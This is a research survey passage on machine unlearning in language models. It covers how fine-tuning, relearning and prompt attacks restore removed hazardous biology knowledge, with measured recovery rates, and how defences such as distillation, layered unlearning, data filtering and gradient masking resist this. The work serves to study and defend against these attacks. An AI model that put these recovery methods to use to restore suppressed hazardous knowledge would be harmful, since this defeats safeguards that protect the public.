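*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence structure matters more for relearning than a related topic, which had been the natural explanation. The models had unlearned ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, and the test was whether they could again give an author's full name. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, often with the missing names included. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors. When the models had been through enough gradient ascent during unlearning, the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while the second quickly restored them.

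Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark in which relearning had seemed to depend on the topic of the training text. Its models had been trained for longer on some texts than on others. With equal training, even meaningless filler text restored Harry Potter knowledge about as well as text about the books did. An experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this finding. Their model had unlearned a pair of names that often appeared together. English text ending in the first name brought back the second every time, but Japanese text ending in the same name did so in only 9 per cent of cases, no more than gibberish did.

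TOFU's questions follow a few fixed patterns, so sentence structure may matter less in ordinary text. Still, a provider that screens customers' fine-tuning data for biology could miss texts that restore hazardous knowledge.

### Measuring how much comes back

To compare methods that start from different scores, it helps to ask how much of the loss further training reverses. If $A$ stands for accuracy on the same test at each stage, the recovered share is

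$$\frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

It is zero if nothing comes back and one if accuracy returns to its original level.

Łucki and colleagues' experiments provide the numbers for such a comparison. They took versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU and NPO, and a third version trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. They fine-tuned each on ten examples from the retain set, which did not contain the hazardous knowledge. For every question they counted the answer letter with the highest probability, so a model could not score badly merely by refusing. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP biology. For RMU, the recovered share is therefore

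$$\frac{61.6 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} \approx 0.92.$$

The table gives WMDP biology and MMLU scores as percentages.

| Method | WMDP biology before fine-tuning | WMDP biology after ten retain-set examples | Recovered share | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 92% | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 66% | 52.1 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 80% | 49.7 |

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training" (meaning refusal training). This is right insofar as RMU, NPO and refusal training all mainly suppress knowledge. Fine-tuning on 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored it in every case. But the knowledge returned more easily after RMU than after refusal training, and less easily after NPO. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples gave the same order, recovering 94 per cent of the knowledge after RMU, 81 per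 cent after refusal training and 51 per cent after NPO. Łucki and colleagues also see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. General damage to the model can't fully explain NPO's greater resistance, because refusal training lowered the MMLU score even more than NPO did.

The ranking also depends on the kind of further training. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B. When they fine-tuned the models on the forget set, NPO and similar methods generally held up better than RMU and refusal training, as in Łucki and colleagues' results. When they fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics problems, RMU held up better than NPO on the multiple-choice test, and refusal training also did well. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model for ordinary work could reasonably prefer a different method from a developer who expects deliberate attempts to restore hazardous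 knowledge.

### The provider's answer

Li and colleagues had already tested for relearning and found that fine-tuning on the forget set could bring the hazardous knowledge back. They replied that the provider can make the model unlearn the knowledge again after any customer fine-tunes it.

This works well when customers fine-tune a model through the provider's service, as long as the provider checks each time that the unlearning worked. Diamant and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging for cases where people can only send the model questions. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that needed no access to the weights left the WMDP biology score at or below 26 per cent for every unlearning method. On Zephyr-7B, however, one such attack raised the score of a model unlearned with a method called ELM from 26.6 to 54.1 per cent.

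The reply does not help with open-weight models or stolen weights. For these, the relearning results describe what an attacker could actually do.

### How a test can mislead

Further training can teach a model facts it had lost. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences from the first three novels, and its familiarity rose almost to the original Llama's level. But Hu and colleagues point out that these sentences directly answer some of the test questions, so part of the recovery may have been new learning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some evaluations teach the model so much new information that they may hide successful unlearning. A useful control would be to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge, because any improvement would have to come from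 the training.

The opposite mistake is to take a failed attack as proof that the knowledge is gone. Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues tested the same published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Both used a version of the same automated search for text to put before the questions. Łucki and colleagues raised the model's WMDP biology score from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent, a recovered share of 70 per cent. Diamant and colleagues raised it only from 31.7 to 36.4 per cent, a recovered share of 14 per cent.

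Deeb and Roger's test has a similar weakness, because a method could pass it by making the model hard to fine-tune while leaving the facts in the weights. Shankar and colleagues note that no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the unlearning method.

A model can also score badly because it is broken. Diamant and colleagues used a language model to write 100 harmless biology questions close to the hazardous ones. The original Llama-3-8B answered all of them correctly, but the RMU version that had resisted their attacks well answered only 26 per cent correctly. It may therefore have resisted the attacks because it was generally unable to answer biology questions. When the researchers began the prompt with other harmless questions and their answers, four of the five unlearning methods scored exactly 25 per cent on both Llama and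 Zephyr. A model that always chose the same letter would get this score if the right answers were spread evenly across the letters.

No human expert checked the harmless biology questions, and the original models' near-perfect scores suggest that they were easier than intended. If so, the unlearned models' failures on them are more worrying. The damage can also be easy to miss. RMU barely changed Zephyr-7B's MMLU score, but its score on the harmless questions fell from 98 to 47 per cent. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) found that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7 per cent of test cases that the original model could answer.

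Letting a model write its own answers helps with this problem but does not solve it. Fan and colleagues found that free answers to WMDP questions contained the right information 70 per cent of the time for the original Llama-3-8B, 16 per cent for the RMU version and 2 per cent for the NPO version. RMU had therefore left more usable knowledge than its near-chance multiple-choice score suggested. NPO's lower figure may not mean more thorough removal, because the NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model at following instructions and solving mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with biology.

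## Making the removal last

An unlearned model usually regains hazardous knowledge with far less training than a model that never had it would need. Researchers have several explanations for this, most of them based on how little unlearning changes the weights.

### Why relearning is fast

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. In their main experiment they tried to make a trained classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier will recognise an ordinary aeroplane even in a picture it has never seen. A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures labelled about half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level. The researchers then fine-tuned all the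 classifiers on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The retrained classifier's accuracy on those pictures stayed near 50 per cent, while that of several unlearned classifiers rose to nearly 100, so the information must have stayed in their weights.

The classifiers that relearned most easily had moved least from their original weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured this as the distance $\lVert\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{unlearned}}\rVert_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. To test whether distance itself helps, they built one method that adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage with the retain set, and another that rewards distance directly during training. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods, but the most resistant methods were the least accurate on new pictures.

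In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on only the English text. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two gave almost identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. So even an unlearning method that produced perfect outputs could leave the knowledge in the weights.

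*Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) relates relearning to the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights. Unlearning may end at a sharp minimum, where the unlearning loss is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Further training can then bring the knowledge back by moving the weights only a short way.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning and relearning. They split the activations on forget-set text into principal components, directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first few components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. Changes along the minor components were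 smaller but harder to reverse.

A simplified model of training predicts both results. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along component $k$, unlearning produces a squared change roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. The share of that change that $T$ steps of relearning reverse is about

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along one component. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would have reversed only about 2 per cent. The derivation assumes that the relearning texts resemble the forget set, so it doesn't obviously explain why unrelated text can also bring knowledge back.

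Other researchers focus on what unlearning adds to a model. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearning turns previously inactive weights into suppressors and leaves the weights that produce the hazardous answers intact. Fine-tuning for almost any purpose can then disturb the suppressors. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that one such mechanism covers the whole forget set, which would explain why training on some forgotten facts restores the others. These explanations could all be true, since a small change that affects the whole forget set in the same way would be easy to reverse.

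### Unlearning built to resist relearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to end training in a flat region of the loss. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the most damaging small change $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon),$$

where $\rho$ limits the size of the change. This takes about twice as much computing per step as ordinary unlearning, which is still cheap, but the protection seems weak. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned SAM models on the removed material for up to 500 steps, and their resistance deteriorated considerably. Xiao and colleagues used Deeb and Roger's test, which trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and asks about the rest. They found small and inconsistent gains, often with some loss of general ability.

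Xiao and colleagues' own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of each layer away from their original values. They also tried adding CIR, an earlier method that filters dominant directions out of each weight update. The table shows their results on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested on the other 20. The original model scored 64.0 per cent on the WMDP biology questions and 65.1 on MMLU.

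| Method | WMDP biology after unlearning | WMDP biology after relearning | Recovered share | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 62% | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 58% | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 55% | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 23% | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 85% | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 18% | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 9% | 64.5 |

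MCU does little for either method by itself. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU then halves what is left. The best combination barely reduces general knowledge, which makes it the most promising of the remedies that need little compute. It did less well on cybersecurity, where the recovered share was 18 per cent. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

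Layered unlearning is designed so that no single mechanism suppresses the whole forget set. Qian and colleagues split the set into parts A, B and C. They train the model to unlearn A while retaining B and C, then A and B while retaining C, and finally all three. To retain B while losing A, the model has to suppress A separately, and that suppression should survive later retraining on B or C.

On Zephyr-7B with RMU, layering reduced relearning in only one direction. After fine-tuning on questions from C, accuracy on A was 26 per cent with layering and 43 per cent without. But after fine-tuning on A, accuracy on C was 50 per cent with layering and 45 per cent without. A developer could put the most dangerous material in A, the first part, but the protection would depend on an attacker not already having some of it. Fine-tuning on ordinary text about C instead of questions raised the layered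 model's accuracy on A to 36 per cent. The method also needs more computation and careful tuning at every stage, and becomes harder to apply as the number of parts grows.

Lee and colleagues go further and replace the weights through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to copy the predictions of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. An unlearned teacher doesn't display the hazardous knowledge, so a student that starts from random weights has little chance to pick it up. In experiments with Korean and with arithmetic, such students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation protected the student less well when the teacher was unlearned with RMU, which had damaged the arithmetic skills that the teacher was supposed to keep.

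Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weights to discard. A larger $\alpha$ gave more resistance but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, in fine-tuning tests of up to 500 steps. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing that retraining would take, and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

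Those results come from very small models. Lee and colleagues tested the larger Gemma-2-2B on WMDP against seven kinds of fine-tuning attack. Distillation slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training. This is plausible, but testing it would require much more training.

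### Never learning the knowledge

Data filtering avoids the problem of hidden knowledge by leaving hazardous texts out of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract technical terms from the biology papers in WMDP's forget set. Documents containing at least two of these terms were then checked with a classifier for hazardous content. More than 90 per cent of documents didn't need this second check, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by the list of terms, 8 to 9 per cent of the total.

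O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability outside biology, but the filter was far from precise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier was set to catch 98 per cent of the hazardous material, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous.

Ordinary WMDP wasn't a good enough test of what the models had failed to learn. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent of its biology questions right, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

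The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. This test was demanding because the WMDP questions are based on the same papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous material.

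### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. A model that can search the web might therefore find and use the missing facts, although a person with the same search tool could often find them too.

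Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how models process the subject. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. This is a partial exception to the rule that changing the weights can't protect against a user pasting in the missing information. Suppression and filtering can therefore complement each other, and O'Brien and colleagues got their best results by combining them. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract supplied.

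For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for vetted users.

### The 80-dollar recovery

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a less encouraging conclusion about specialised biological models. Several of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in *Deep Ignorance*. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in protein sequences. They can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

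The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting them, but barely affected predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences almost entirely restored performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model.

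The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* comes partly from whether training is measured in steps or dollars. O'Brien and colleagues present ten thousand steps as training that their models withstood. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost about 50 dollars, and they treat it as enough to reverse the filtering. The protein models needed up to 1.4 billion tokens to recover, over four times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, but the price of computing would not deter a determined attacker in either case.

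Access to the removed data is probably a more important difference. Most viral protein sequences are public, and the 80 dollars doesn't include the cost of finding and preparing them. Suitable texts about biological weapons may be much harder to collect, and someone who has them can simply read them. But nobody can tell how a mutation will behave by reading a database of protein sequences, so restoring a protein model gives an attacker predictions that the data alone would not.

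The studies also measured different things. Maiwald and colleagues counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model on viral proteins it had not seen. A model can do this by learning patterns that related proteins share. WMDP tests separate facts, and learning one often doesn't teach the model another. Results in the protein study also varied more than its averages show, with a single family of viruses accounting for about 78 per cent of the largest model's loss in predicting hidden amino acids.

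Model size may matter too, since recovery took three to six times as much computing for the 3-billion-parameter protein model as for one with 650 million. Maiwald and colleagues think the computing needed could become a real obstacle to recovery in much larger models. The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

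Filtering fails when hazardous documents slip past the filter, and it leaves the developer with no full version of the model for vetted users. Shilov and colleagues address both problems with Selective Gradient Masking, which resembles the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built. They reserve a small set of weights in every layer for the hazardous subject. When the model trains on text labelled hazardous, only the reserved weights change. On some of the text labelled harmless, the procedure switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

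Unlabelled hazardous text still tends to change mainly the reserved weights, because they already specialise in the subject. In one experiment, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to the reserved weights of a small bilingual model and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

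Shilov and colleagues then used the method to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of biology and other articles, it took 350 steps to predict biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on strictly filtered data also took 350 steps, while one unlearned with RMU took only 50. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 to 6 per cent less efficient. These models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so the experiment measured only how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model trained with their method, like one trained on filtered data, could still use the removed facts if a prompt supplied them.

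### What developers do

Filtering has moved from research into practice. O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic about filtering harmful content from training data. In these statements, no company explained precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell how much hazardous knowledge the models lack. Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The protein model ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

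There is much less evidence of unlearning in released models. Shilov, O'Brien, Maiwald and their colleagues all discuss unlearning as a research method, but mention only filtering when they describe what developers do. Their papers are mainly about filtering and its alternatives, so this omission is weak evidence that no developer uses unlearning.
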